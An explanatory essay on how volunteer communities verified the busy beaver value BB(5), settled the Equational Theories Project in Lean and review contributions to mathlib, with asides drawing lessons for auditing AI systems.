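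Even the accepted proof of S(4) depends partly on one person's judgement. Brady reported in his 1983 paper that he had examined the last holdouts, the machines no method had settled, by reading long printouts of their behaviour, and had determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would ever stop.

As far as anyone can tell, Georgiev did very well. The n-gram decider is a simplified version of his main technique, and each of the 13 hardest machines was either among his 43 holdouts or one he claimed to have solved by hand. He co-authored the 2025 paper. But for about 20 years, others could not build on his result as an established fact without first redoing much of it.

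### Reproduction by an independent contributor

Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 with rules meant to avoid this problem. He first published a database of 88,664,064 machines that had not halted within 47,176,870 steps. Contributors then wrote deciders to show that these machines never halt. The project accepted a decider only after two checks:

- Another contributor had to write the algorithm again independently and get matching results.
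- Somebody had to write a proof in ordinary mathematical language that the algorithm was correct.

The checks catch different mistakes. If one programmer types "less than" instead of "at most", the two programs will probably give different answers for some machine, and comparing their lists will show which one. If the idea behind the decider is wrong, both programs may produce the same list, and the problem has to be found through the written proof. Even together, the checks don't guarantee that the code matches the proof, because two programmers might misread the description in the same way and produce matching wrong answers.

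Contributors to this community do make reasoning errors. In July 2026, one called Azerty was working on a related problem about a tiny programming language, CounterScript. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the community's monthly digest, reports that Azerty found a logical leap in a claimed equivalence days after publishing a list with a single holdout. The programs had to be listed again, which left the same holdout. That month, another contributor announced that a system halted. When Shawn Ligocki, a long-time Busy Beaver researcher, simulated it carefully, it turned out to be an unsolved and probably very hard case. People caught both errors by rechecking the work, and an error in a decider for S(5) could have gone unnoticed if nobody had done so.

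Auditors could adopt the rule about reproduction without a proof assistant. It worked well here because a decider gives the same answer every time and a computer can compare the lists of answers line by line. Two people who test the same AI system will rarely get identical outputs, so they would have to agree beforehand on how much difference counts as disagreement.

### An anonymous proof in Coq

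The founders had only dreamed of using proof assistants. Most participants thought that producing the list of machines inside one would take too much computation, so the list would always have to come from an ordinary program that everyone trusted. In spring 2024 mxdys surprised them by releasing Coq-BB5, which produced the list inside the Coq proof assistant. The first release left 82 machines undecided, the second left only Skelet #17, and the third left none. The Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* announced the result on 2 July 2024 and credits more than ten other contributors whose work mxdys used or improved.

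Coq-BB5 has 27,274 lines of Coq and 638 lemmas, plus 10,553 lines and 319 lemmas in files that include Kądziołka and Yuen's proofs. Coq doesn't just check a record of what the deciders found. The deciders are programs inside the proof, with proofs that their answers are correct, and Coq runs them on all 181 million machines. HOL Light, the main system behind Flyspeck, would not have allowed this. The first complete run took about 13 hours on a standard laptop. Contributors later cut this to 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, by splitting the tree into parts and using a faster way of running programs in Coq. (The faster way translates the programs into machine code, so it adds a compiler to the trusted base.)

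With the Coq proof, nobody had to trust the published database of machines or compare two versions of a decider any more. The written correctness proofs were no longer needed either, because Coq had checked formal proofs about the code it ran.

Readers still have to check the theorem's statement themselves. The project put the statement and all the definitions it uses in a separate file of 121 lines, with comments, which Blanchard and colleagues say a person can read without knowing Coq. When the proof finishes, Coq prints the one axiom the proof relies on, which is that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Almost all mathematicians accept this axiom, and a more complicated proof could have avoided it.

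Two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, reviewed the work. The project's register entry for *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024) records that they agreed that the formal statement means "BB(5) = 47,176,870", that the proof compiles without problems, and that it uses only that axiom. Experts also looked for signs that the proof exploited a bug in Coq, a sensible precaution with tens of thousands of lines from an unknown person. Adams had warned about this kind of attack after Flyspeck. Forster and Zimmermann later became co-authors of the paper, so they are no longer outsiders, but the file they vouched for is short enough for any sceptic to read.

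In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proof from Coq into a second proof assistant, Lean, except for the parts on Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Lean versions of those parts existed by 25 July. A soundness bug in Coq alone can therefore no longer lead people to accept a wrong value for S(5), provided someone has read the Lean statement as carefully as the Coq one.

Explaining the proof to people took longer than checking it. The paper appeared online on 15 September 2025 after more than a year of writing, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), and Stérin presented it at a leading conference on theoretical computer science in June 2026. The formal proof came first, unlike with the Kepler conjecture, and the paper is a guide to it.

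### How the volunteers organised themselves

Blanchard and colleagues describe the project as a hub with spokes. One person or a small group would make a discovery, usually a new decider, and bring it to a central Discord server. The project had no overall plan for dividing the work. By the time of the paper, the server had about 1,300 members, about 100 of them active in a given month. Some 400 people had written 135,000 messages.

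Contributors could use any programming language, and they shared more than 20 collections of deciders in languages from C++ and Haskell to PHP. This freedom caused few problems under the old rules, because the project compared the programs' results and didn't need to merge their code. It also let contributors introduce machine-checked proofs, which eventually replaced those rules, although nobody had decided that the project should use a proof assistant. One contributor began verifying deciders in the language Dafny in 2022, Kądziołka soon did the same in Coq, and mxdys built on that work. The Equational Theories Project, which began shortly after the BB(5) announcement, instead required Lean from the start.

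The authors think that welcoming anonymous people helped contributors feel at ease. They report no trolls and little need for moderation. Anonymity was also safe because neither set of checks depended on who had written a decider. By contrast, a report of a model's behaviour that nobody can reproduce is only as credible as the person who made it.

The number of machines left in the database was public, and the authors say this clearly stimulated collaboration. A newcomer could find out what remained, pick some machines and watch the number fall. The count showed how much work was left because the database contained every machine that mattered. A list of an AI system's known open problems is not complete in this way, so it may get shorter while problems nobody has thought of remain.

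The group found it harder to keep track of what it had learned than of the machines. Some volunteers, whom the paper calls research maintainers, took on the job of organising this knowledge, much as maintainers do for open-source software. Even so, many newcomers reported feeling overwhelmed by the disorder. The community has since added more structure. Its public register lists 75 contributions and shows which depend on which, although it describes its own review system as "extremely minimal". Anyone can add an item to the monthly digest, which Ligocki edits.

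Much of the evidence behind these summaries is still in chat messages, which can disappear. In August 2026 members discussed how to archive the messages that the wiki cites. According to BusyBeaverWiki, members had earlier rejected a public archive of everything because it would have changed how they talked. In September a contributor began an opt-in archive. Auditors who work in public would face the same conflict between a complete record and relaxed conversation. They would probably need the record more, because judgements about a model's behaviour, unlike Coq proofs, often can't be assessed without the discussion that led to them.

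### The six-state problem

The volunteers are now working on S(6), for which tree normal form leaves about 33 billion machines. Two things make it much harder than S(5). The first is that some machines halt only after an enormous number of steps. The current record is above 2↑↑↑5, a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. Nobody can run these machines step by step, so contributors need programs that prove shortcuts.

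The other difficulty is that some machines, which contributors call Cryptids, seem to encode hard mathematics. The best known is Antihydra, which contributors identified in June 2024. It starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

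If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will never happen. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance below one in 10 to the power of 224,394,394. No AI auditor could hope for evidence that strong, but it isn't a proof. The problem also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard. Caution is justified in practice too, because bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when contributors have already proved that it won't, as Blanchard and colleagues note. They predict that S(6) will never be proved, though they acknowledge that such predictions have a poor record.

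The number of other holdouts is falling quickly. BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,458,704 in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the progress, because the newer figure leaves out machines whose outcome follows from that of another machine on the list. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 1,303 with those machines included. The same page reports that AI has helped far more with the last thousand or so holdouts than it did with BB(5). In September 2026 alone, the shorter count fell from 999 to 797, which BusyBeaverWiki attributes largely to AI solvers.

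The community doesn't accept such results at once. In August mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines, and the digest listed two as confirmed and 18 as under review. For a related problem, with two states and five symbols, a contributor used GPT-6 and another AI system, Aristotle, to write Lean proofs that settled 22 machines. The wiki then listed 37 holdouts unofficially and 59 officially. The two counts matched on 3 November, after mxdys confirmed the proofs in Rocq. Confirmation can be quick. On 4 September a Discord user claimed to have proved that one of the six-state machines never halts, and mxdys confirmed it in Rocq the next day.

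Keeping two counts lets people share unconfirmed work without presenting it as settled, and AI auditors could easily do the same. But mxdys confirmed the work in both cases and also publishes the main list of six-state holdouts. Anyone who knows Rocq can recheck the finished proofs, so nobody has to trust mxdys, but the work might slow down considerably if mxdys stopped.

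## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million questions in one checked repository

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched the Equational Theories Project on 25 September 2024. The BB(5) volunteers had started using a proof assistant late in their project, and Tao wanted to see whether a crowd could use one from the first day to do new mathematics. He had suggested the same problem on social media a year earlier, but nobody had volunteered, according to slides from a 2025 talk by Bolan and colleagues.

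More than 50 people took part in the project, and they finished on 14 April 2025. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) describes the results and how the group organised itself. The contributors also kept a public log, *Thoughts and impressions thread*, which Tao (2024) opened on the project's second day.

### 4,694 laws

The project is about operations that turn two things into one, as addition turns 2 and 3 into 5. A magma is any collection with such an operation, written ⋄. The operation doesn't have to follow any other rules, so x ⋄ y need not equal y ⋄ x. A law is an equation that holds whichever elements the letters stand for. The commutative law is x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and the associative law is x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z.

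There are 4,694 laws that use ⋄ at most four times, if we count laws as the same when they differ only in variable names or in which side comes first. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The task was to decide this for every ordered pair of different laws, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

One easy question is whether a magma that satisfies x = x ⋄ y also satisfies x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ x). It does, because the first law holds for any element y, and replacing y with the element y ⋄ x gives the second law. In Lean the proof is `h x (y ◇ x)`, where `h` stands for the first law.

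The commutative law does not imply the associative law. One counterexample is a magma whose elements are rock, paper and scissors. Here x ⋄ y is the winner when x and y differ, and x ⋄ x = x. The order of x and y doesn't affect the result, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (rock ⋄ paper) ⋄ scissors = paper ⋄ scissors = scissors, while rock ⋄ (paper ⋄ scissors) = rock ⋄ scissors = rock.

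Some false implications have no finite counterexample. In every finite magma, x = y ⋄ ((y ⋄ (x ⋄ z)) ⋄ z) implies x = (x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ x)) ⋄ x, so searching finite tables cannot refute this implication. The integers give a counterexample when x ⋄ y is defined as 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is half of y rounded down. This operation satisfies the first law, but when x is 1, the right side of the second law equals 0.

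### Deriving most answers from a few

Nobody proved 22 million separate theorems in Lean, which would have taken far too long to compile. The contributors proved a small share and derived the rest:

- **Transitivity.** If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Refutations spread too. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C.
- **Equivalent laws.** The law x ⋄ y = z ⋄ w makes all products equal. So does x ⋄ x = y ⋄ z, because every product has to equal every square. The two laws imply each other, so an answer about one is also an answer about the other. The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 such groups.
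- **Mirror images.** Reversing every product in a true implication gives another true one. The easy example above, reversed, shows that x = y ⋄ x implies x = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ x.

The largest group has 1,496 laws, all equivalent to x = y, which holds only when a magma has a single element. One of them is x = y ⋄ z, whose right side doesn't depend on x, so all elements must be equal. A one-element magma satisfies every law, so each law in this group implies all the others on the list. This gives about 7 million implications, or 86 percent of the true ones.

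Lean proofs of 10,657 theorems were enough to determine all 8,178,279 true implications, including the 4,694 trivial cases of a law implying itself. Vlad Tsyrklevich, a contributor, calculated in Tao's log that 8,373 would have been enough. The contributors checked 586,925 refutations for the 13,855,357 false implications, many of them grouped into single theorems. For example, one theorem gives a six-element table that satisfies two laws and breaks 23 others, so it refutes 46 implications. Altogether, Lean directly checked about 2.7 percent of the answers.

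Ordinary programs outside Lean derive the other 97 percent. Tsyrklevich pointed out that a bug in these programs would mean the results were less complete than everyone believed. Contributors discussed a single Lean theorem that would cover the whole table, which Bolan and colleagues say is possible in principle. The risk seems small, since the rules are simple and anyone can write a second program to apply them, though the Coq proof of BB(5) has no such gap.

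Auditors of AI systems rarely have rules like these for inferring one answer from another. A model that refuses one harmful request might still comply with a similar one.

### Brute force, provers and people

Contributors tested all 4.3 billion multiplication tables with two to four elements, which took 165 processor-hours. A set of 524 of these tables refutes 13,632,566 implications, or 98.4 percent of the false ones. (The paper gives 96.3 percent, which seems to be the share for tables with at most three elements.) Testing every five-element table was infeasible, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them.

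Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs on their own, and simpler programs proved the true implications. One of the simpler programs substituted laws into each other and found about 15,000 implications, from which about four million more followed. By 5 October, ten days after the launch, a prover called Vampire had proved the last of the true implications. Tao hoped the project would find some deep implication that mathematicians had missed, "mathematics from Mars", but it found none.

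Nobody had to trust the provers, because they recorded their steps and other programs turned the records into Lean proofs. This was a sensible precaution, since users made mistakes. Prover9, for example, applies "for all" to an entire formula unless the user restricts it, and slips of this kind led to false proofs of an implication that was still open at the end of 2025. The prover's steps were valid, but the statement it was given was not the one the user meant to prove. A Lean proof would have had to end in the intended statement.

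The easy methods left about a thousand questions, or one in 22,000. The log shows how the number fell:

| Date | Implications still unsettled |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | about 3 million, counting equivalent laws once |
| 5 October | about 30,000 |
| 12 October | 761 |
| 14 October | 364 |
| 29 October | 20 |
| 23 November | none, but some had only informal proofs |
| 14 April 2025 | none, with everything checked in Lean |

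All of the last thousand turned out to be false, and many needed infinite counterexamples. An early breakthrough concerned two laws that contributors nicknamed Asterix, x = y ⋄ (x ⋄ (y ⋄ x)), and Obelix, x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ (y ⋄ (y ⋄ x)). Asterix implies Obelix in every finite magma. To show that it doesn't in general, they built an infinite table greedily, one entry at a time:

1. Start with a few entries that already break Obelix but don't break Asterix.
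2. Choose a blank entry and fill it, with a new element if necessary, so that Asterix still isn't broken.
3. Continue forever, in an order that gets to every blank eventually.

The hard part is finding rules for the second step that guarantee it never gets stuck. Once people had found such rules for Asterix, programs could use the same method on hundreds of other implications.

About two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest shows that x = (y ⋄ y) ⋄ ((y ⋄ x) ⋄ y) does not imply x = x ⋄ ((x ⋄ x) ⋄ (x ⋄ x)). It took months to find and formalise, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. According to the discussion between Srinivas and Tao (2025), the organisers split the first half of a long proof into small tasks for volunteers, much as Hales had done with the text of Flyspeck.

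### Claiming a task

The project kept everything in one repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A contribution usually went through these steps:

1. An organiser posted a task, often after a discussion on the chat platform Zulip.
2. A volunteer claimed it by leaving a comment. A script made sure that only one person held a task at a time, and volunteers could give tasks back.
3. The volunteer submitted a proposed change to the repository.
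4. Scripts rebuilt the project with the change, replayed the proofs through Lean's kernel, ran the independent checker Lean4Lean and looked for extra axioms. Programmers call this automatic rebuilding and rechecking continuous integration.
5. An organiser reviewed the change and merged it.

Tao kept the list of claims by hand in an earlier project and for the first few days of this one, but by the third day was calling that method extraordinarily time-consuming. The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated version. Auditors could also adopt it, since none of it depends on Lean.

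The Equational Theories Project's public page labels an answer "proven" if Lean has verified it and "conjectured" if a person or program has claimed it without Lean verification. On 14 October the dashboard listed 540 implications without a Lean proof, 22 of which had a conjectured answer. Contributors could build on a conjectured result at once, and everyone could see that it still needed formalising. The Busy Beaver community keeps official and unofficial counts of holdouts for the same purpose.

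The two statuses also let people contribute without knowing Lean. Matthew Bolan, who worked on many of the hard cases, reported in late November 2024 still being unable even to attempt writing Lean code. Others formalised the arguments.

Scripts updated the dashboard from the Lean files after every change, so it didn't depend on anyone's progress reports. On another page, visitors could enter a multiplication table and see which laws it satisfied. If the table refuted an open implication, the page gave instructions for submitting it.

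### What contributors recorded at the time

Two days into the project, Tao wrote that it was moving far faster than expected. Shreyas Srinivas, who became one of the maintainers (the people who reviewed changes and kept the scripts running), noticed that quick contributors took most of the tasks before slower contributors could start. Tao hoped that adding harder tasks would help.

The claiming system covered posted tasks, but people running their own searches could still duplicate each other's work. On the third day Nicholas Carlini announced 19,000 computer-generated proofs and asked Tsyrklevich, who was also using brute force, whether they overlapped with his. Contributors also developed a theory of "free magmas" before they realised that mathlib already had one. By then, replacing their version didn't seem worth the work.

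Lean's speed was a bottleneck. Tsyrklevich needed a minute to load a file with the 4,694 definitions, until he found a way to make his searches about ten times faster. A week after the launch, the group replaced the symbol for the operation throughout the code because the new one compiled much faster.

Some mistakes were in the bookkeeping, not in the proofs, so Lean could not have caught them. On 3 October a reporting error briefly led the group to think it had answers, proven or conjectured, to 99.958 percent of the questions, when the real figure was about 95 percent. In November Tsyrklevich found a bug in his own calculations for a follow-up question restricted to finite magmas, so those results were less complete than the group had thought.

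The maintainers had the heaviest workload. The project began with three and soon had four, and Srinivas was going through huge submissions by the third day. "Maintenance is a full time job", he concluded on 12 October. Tao suggested that a larger project would need paid staff, but withdrew the claim after Mario Carneiro, the author of Lean4Lean, replied that mathlib was arguably larger and had run mostly on volunteers. Mathlib had years to train its maintainers, though, compared with two weeks for this project.

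Modern AI contributed little to the project, though Tao had expected it to produce many proofs. The slides by Bolan and colleagues call it "the dog that did not bark". Language models helped write the visualisation pages and complete lines of Lean code. In one case ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that, once people had verified them, settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing that people hadn't already thought of. This is weak evidence about current AI, which has since settled many of the six-state Busy Beaver holdouts. By May 2025, Tao was already using Claude and ChatGPT to formalise one of the harder true implications, as *Using Claude, ChatGPT to Formalise A Theorem About Magmas in Lean* (2025) shows.

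Contributors also trained a small neural network on 60 percent of the answers, and it predicted held-out answers with 99.7 percent accuracy. At that rate, it would get about 66,000 answers wrong across the whole table, with nothing to show which ones.

### What Lean changed

Bolan and colleagues compare their project with Polymath, a series of open online collaborations. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Polymath began when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone with something to say about a problem to join. It needed human moderators to review and combine the contributions, which they could not have done for 22 million answers. With Lean, the maintainers could accept tens of thousands of lines of computer-generated proof from people they had never met.

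I would not credit all of the speed to Lean, though.

The organisers chose a problem that suited a crowd because it had millions of separate questions, most of them easy, and contributors needed almost no background to start. A few lines of ordinary code can also check a refutation by a finite table, so 98 percent of the false implications hardly needed a proof assistant. Lean mattered more for the provers' output and for the long infinite constructions, where a reader could easily miss an error.

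The refutation of one implication, numbered 1516 → 255, shows both the benefit and a drawback of machine checking. Three contributors formalising it in January 2025 found three problems in the informal proof, two of which were not straightforward to fix. One of the contributors, Lorenzo Luccioli, counted at least eight cases in one step. The informal proof mentioned only one of them, and its argument failed in two of the others. Luccioli thought a human review could easily have missed this. Tao agreed that the proof was too complex for casual review, but added that nobody had checked it carefully by hand because everyone knew Lean eventually would.

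Formal checking from the start therefore didn't make every early claim reliable. The group had an informal answer to every question within two months but needed almost five more to formalize the last proofs in Lean. The delay did no harm because the unfinished results were labeled "conjectured", so nobody mistook them for finished proofs.

The project still needed organisers even though Lean checked the proofs. Srinivas (2025) objected to a popular article's description of the collaboration as "trustless", because everyone was trusting Lean's kernel and the software around it. Maintainers also had to read the definitions and review scripts that no proof assistant had verified. His main advice to future projects was to appoint many maintainers who understand the mathematics, Lean and at least some of the tools.

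### Sharing the credit

The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so Tao comes thirtieth. Seven list no affiliation. A companion document describes what each author did using CRediT, a standard set of categories for research roles. The paper also thanks other participants by name.

The group wrote the paper much as it had done the mathematics. Tao, Goens and McNeil (2025) discuss sections that people could claim as tasks. The author list was in the public repository, where contributors could check it. In *Talk at "Big proof"*, Tao (2025) asked for comments on the slides before a talk in June 2025, and another contributor replied with a request to update the list of authors and add a missing name.

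Mathematicians who write a paper together normally take joint responsibility for all of it. The Equational Theories Project had 34 authors and several hundred thousand lines of code, so no one could have checked everything personally. A record of who did what matters more in such a project, because one person might find a proof, another formalise it and a third maintain the scripts that checked it.

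## Mathlib: human review of a shared library

Mathlib is a general library of mathematics in Lean that contributors have been building since 2017. It has no set end point, unlike Flyspeck, BB(5) and the Equational Theories Project, which each stopped once contributors had answered a fixed question. Many other Lean projects start from Mathlib's definitions. In August 2026 it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, according to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026).

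Anyone can propose an addition to mathlib, but only its 28 maintainers can accept one. A computer checks every proof, and one of Lean's newer checkers can recheck the whole library in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). But a proposed change typically waits about two weeks for a person to review it.

### What reviewers look for

Reviewers spend little time checking whether proofs are valid. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025) notes that newcomers needn't worry about breaking other people's proofs, because the code won't compile if they do. Reviewers focus most on checking definitions. Mathlib's statement of values describes this as perhaps the most important function of review, because Lean can't check whether a definition means what its author intended.

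Subtracting natural numbers in Lean is a well-known trap because the result is never negative, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop with income i and costs c makes no loss, and writes this as 0 ≤ i − c. If i and c are natural numbers, the statement is true for every shop, including those that lose money, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Baanen and colleagues call accidental use of this subtraction a common mistake, and describe a prototype program that flags it when no nearby assumption rules the problem out.

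Integrals have a similar convention. If a function has no finite integral, mathlib sets the integral to 0, which Rothgang calls a "junk value". For example, the area under the constant function 1 along the whole number line is infinite, but its integral in mathlib is 0. A formal statement that some integral is at most 5 therefore doesn't show that the area is finite. Mathlib uses this convention because it lets many theorems omit the assumption that a function can be integrated, but it can mislead readers who don't know about it.

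A statement's meaning can change even when nobody edits it. Lean lets authors state an assumption once for a whole section of a file. If someone moves code and forgets the line that closes the section, the assumption can carry over to later theorems, which then prove less than they appear to. Mathlib uses dozens of warning programs, called linters, including one that detects missing closing lines.

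Linters can catch these mistakes because each leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. A definition of "prime" that wrongly includes 1 has no such pattern, so someone who knows what a prime is has to read it to find the error.

A correct definition can still be a bad choice, because Lean often allows several equivalent definitions and some make later proofs much harder. Mathlib prefers very general definitions, so that one theorem can serve many fields. For example, it treats vector spaces as a special case of modules instead of defining them separately. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but a newcomer who wants to check a statement about vector spaces first has to learn what a module is.

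Sharing one library also reduces the risk that people use the same word for different things. *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, 2025) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which mathematicians scale in several ways. Combining results that rely on non-equivalent definitions could lead to subtle errors.

### How later use tests a definition

Reviewers miss things, but a wrong definition tends to cause trouble when people build on it. Consider two faulty definitions of "prime". One forgets to exclude 1. The other requires primes to be odd, which excludes 2. Here is what happens to three familiar theorems:

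| Theorem | If 1 counts as prime | If 2 doesn't count as prime |
|---|---|---|
| Every number above 1 has a prime factor | True | False for 2 |
| No number has two different prime factorisations | False, since 6 = 2 × 3 = 1 × 2 × 3 | True |
| There are infinitely many primes | True | True |

Nobody can prove a false theorem in Lean, barring a soundness bug, so a contributor who tries to prove one of the two false entries will get stuck and may eventually suspect the definition. The first theorem exposes a definition that is too narrow, and the second exposes one that is too broad. The third exposes neither problem, so even a long list of proved theorems won't reveal a bad definition if they are all like the third.

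For this reason, reviewers ask authors to supply lemmas that use each new definition. Ideally, only the intended concept would satisfy all the lemmas. Mathlib's statement of values recommends even a partial set, partly because it increases confidence that the definition means what its author intended.

This kind of testing requires people to use the definition. If someone writes a definition for a single theorem and nobody builds on it, a mistake in it can remain indefinitely. AI auditors can similarly test an evaluation by trying it on systems whose behaviour they already know. They would learn less from a surprising result, though, because the evaluation might be bad or the system might really behave strangely.

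### From submission to merging

Mathlib's contribution guide and Baanen and colleagues describe the path of a proposed change, which programmers call a pull request:

1. The author edits a personal copy of the library and submits the changes on GitHub. The guide recommends small submissions, which are easier to review.
2. Continuous integration rebuilds the library with the change. It runs the linters and checks for gaps in proofs, added axioms and attempts to manipulate Lean.
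3. A script labels the change by subject and posts a summary for reviewers, including any lemmas the author has renamed.
4. Anyone can review the change. The author responds to comments and puts it back in the queue, often several times.
5. A member of the reviewer team recommends it to the maintainers. (This step is optional. About a third of accepted changes go through it.)
6. A maintainer approves it.
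7. A program called bors tests it together with the latest version of the library, and merges it if everything still works.

The last step is necessary because two changes that each work alone can fail when combined, for example if one renames a lemma and the other adds a proof that uses the old name. Bors makes sure the main version of mathlib always passes its tests.

Most of the review process frees people to concentrate on what only they can judge. Linters check spacing and line length, so reviewers don't have to argue about them. The process also lets people with different amounts of experience help, since a graduate student can find a badly stated lemma without having permission to change the library.

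Review can still be slow. In mid-2025, the community's list of neglected changes included a 696-line submission that defined free monads, a construction used in programming. It had been in review for 66 days and had no one assigned to it, although two people had approved it and a reviewer had recommended merging it.

### The queue

The library has grown much faster than the group that looks after it. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports 140,000 lines of code and 11 maintainers. By October 2026 de Moura put mathlib at 2.5 million lines, about 18 times as many, while the number of maintainers had risen less than threefold. (The 2019 count leaves out blank lines and comments, so the true growth may be somewhat smaller.)

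AI did not create the backlog. Commelin wrote in *PSA: queue crisis* (July 2022) that the queue had "sky-rocketed" over a few weeks and that neglected submissions were causing stress. By September 2025, mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests, according to its contribution guide, including unfinished work and changes whose authors still had to respond. The *Roadmap* of the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, puts the number waiting for review at about 300, with a median wait of around two weeks. A change that needs three rounds of review can therefore easily take more than a month.

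One of several remedies the community has tried is to assign reviewers automatically, based on their expertise and how much work they can take on. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, reports that this stops people from assuming someone else will do the review, and that it shows which subjects lack reviewers. But some assigned changes still sit untouched, and a person has to follow up on them.

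Another is a public dashboard that shows how long each change has spent in review. GitHub shows only when something last happened, so a passing comment can make a neglected submission look active. Auditors could keep a similar record of how long each reported AI failure has waited for someone to reproduce it.

The Mathlib Initiative also plans a professional editorial team of research mathematicians to sort submissions and do first reviews. It aimed to respond within a week in 90 percent of review rounds by September 2026. During the Equational Theories Project, Tao suggested that larger projects would need paid staff, and Carneiro offered mathlib as a counterexample, but the Initiative's plan suggests that Tao was at least partly right.

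Training more reviewers may help most in the long run. The first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp was held in Stockholm over four days from 30 March 2026, and most of the contributors who attended were early in their careers. Two graduate students, Hannah and Rida, describe it in *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*. Rida had reviewed changes for two years but struggled to suggest more than minor style improvements. Hannah had never reviewed any and felt insecure about criticising people with more experience. The participants reviewed real submissions in three groups, and the group leaders then reviewed their reviews. Hannah found it useful to phrase doubts as questions about why an author had made a choice. Both students have continued reviewing, and Rothgang announced another bootcamp for January 2027.

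The enthusiasm of two participants is weak evidence that the bootcamp shortened the queue. But the bootcamp does suggest that people can learn to judge definitions by practising on real cases with feedback. That is encouraging for AI auditing, where much of the work also depends on judgement.

Every week, a script reports known shortcuts in the code that need cleaning up. Baanen and colleagues warn that measuring progress this way draws people to the problems the script counts. The community therefore keeps a separate discussion for problems the script can't count, such as unwritten rules that newcomers have no way of knowing.

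### Rules for AI-written contributions

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but its contribution guide requires contributors to explain which AI tools they used and how, to understand everything the AI wrote, and to vouch for all the code they submit. A label marks submissions with a substantial amount of AI-written code. Rothgang adds that contributors may not use AI to write their comments on GitHub or Zulip.

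As of March 2026, the guide said that AI-written code missed mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that submissions from people who don't want to learn Lean take maintainers more effort than they are worth. AI has improved since then, but according to Anthropic, even the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude produced in August was not in a form suitable for mathlib.

Contributors disagreed about the disclosure rule. In September 2025, Alfredo Moreira-Rosa argued that labelling AI use was irrelevant and that the community could simply ban people who flooded it with bad submissions. Michael Rothgang replied that knowing what kind of help an author had used changed what a reviewer should look for.

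The rule seems reasonable, but it departs from how the BB(5) volunteers worked. They could accept a proof from the anonymous mxdys because Coq checked it and the theorem's statement was short. Mathlib's reviewers also have to judge design, which has no automatic checker, and they teach as they review. A beginner who gets detailed comments may become a reviewer in a few years. When the author only pastes those comments into a chatbot, the reviewer's effort produces nothing beyond the code, and many reviewers will only work on submissions from human authors.

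### The case for coordinated growth

Kevin Buzzard leads a human project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needs many facts about elliptic curves that mathlib lacks. In February 2026 he observed that most maintainers seemed horrified by the idea of letting AI write mathlib, and asked what exactly was wrong with the idea. He expected AI to produce correct but poor code, with proofs ten times longer than an expert's and unnecessary definitions that had no supporting lemmas.

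In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) support formalising nearly all of mathematics with a lot of help from AI, but they object to doing it as fast as possible and think a bad formalisation is worse than none. They argue that hardly anyone doubted most of the established theorems AI has formalised, so a formal proof is valuable mainly if people can use it to do more mathematics.

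Their main example is the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof, which the company Math, Inc. finished with AI in February 2026. The human team that had been preparing the proof tried to clean up the AI's code, found the cleanup wasn't worth the effort, and started again, still using AI. Buzzard likewise intends to continue the Fermat project despite Claude's 13 million lines.

These examples are better evidence that unusable code wastes money than that it does lasting damage, because in both cases people went on to do the work properly. The authors worry that a much larger, badly run effort could discourage good research and disrupt the norms that research depends on, perhaps making it hard or even impossible for the field to recover. That is plausible, but so far it is a prediction.

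They do want to move quickly by ordinary standards. Their proposals, which Alonso (2026) summarises in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, include public review, no duplicate definitions and no accepting bad code in the hope of fixing it later. They estimate that people and AI could formalise most of mathematics within three years, and they ask for a non-profit platform controlled by mathematicians.

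### The case for large AI-written libraries

Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that AI is producing new mathematics faster than anyone can formalise the background it depends on. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Lean version of the disproof took about 33,000 lines when it assumed two known results from number theory, and 1.2 million when it proved everything. Research groups keep doing this kind of work separately, in code that doesn't fit together, and Asher thinks they should do it once and share the result.

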